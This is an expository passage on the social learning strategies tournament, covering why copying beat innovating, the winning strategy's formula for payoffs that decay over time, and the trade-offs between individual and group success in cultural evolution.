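Agents lived for 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which usually inherited their parent's strategy, so good strategies spread. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for choosing between the moves. The strategies competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

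Agents using the top two strategies learned almost entirely by observing, although innovating took no longer and was more accurate. The organisers had expected a mixture of copying and innovating to win. Copying won even when observers got no information about payoffs, and even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

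Copying worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs average 10 coins, an innovator can expect 10, because it picks a behaviour at random. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours pays 15 on average, and the best of five pays about 23. An agent that copies one with five known behaviours therefore benefits from that agent's choice without repeating its search. When Rendell et al. removed this tendency to perform the best known behaviour, copying did badly.

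The winning strategy, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, also allowed for information going out of date. It estimated the current payoff of a behaviour as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)

where w is the payoff it remembered, i is the number of rounds since it learned this, m is the average payoff of all behaviours and p is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round. If it remembered a payoff of 20 from ten rounds ago and the average was 10, it would expect about 19 with p = 0.01, but only 13.5 with p = 0.1. Successful strategies spent little time learning, and did most of it when payoffs had just fallen.

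Copying was advantageous unless conditions changed very fast. Rendell et al. matched the winning strategy against a version of it that only innovated, and that version could not establish itself until payoffs had a 50% chance of changing every round.

However, this success depended on some agent finding new behaviours. When the payoff from a common behaviour falls, a copier can switch only to behaviours that other agents already perform. Rendell et al. tested populations in which all agents used the same strategy. Without copying mistakes, populations that relied entirely on observing could not keep their payoffs high. With mistakes, an agent occasionally picked up a behaviour that nobody was performing, so the mistakes served as exploration. In mixed populations, the top two strategies still came first and second without any mistakes, because other agents introduced new behaviours that they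 could copy.

The strategies that were best for individual agents were not best for the group. When all agents in a population used the same strategy, they tended to earn less with one of the tournament's most successful strategies than with a less successful one. Copiers did well by using other agents' discoveries, but as copiers spread, fewer agents were left to make discoveries.

Copying also helped populations keep what they had found. In a second analysis, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found that populations that copied more knew more behaviours and remembered them for longer, although they performed fewer of them at any one time. When payoffs changed, agents could fall back on known behaviours they had not been using.

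The simulation leaves out practice, since an agent can perform a behaviour perfectly as soon as it has observed it. But a zebra finch that has memorised its father's song still needs about two months of singing to reproduce it.
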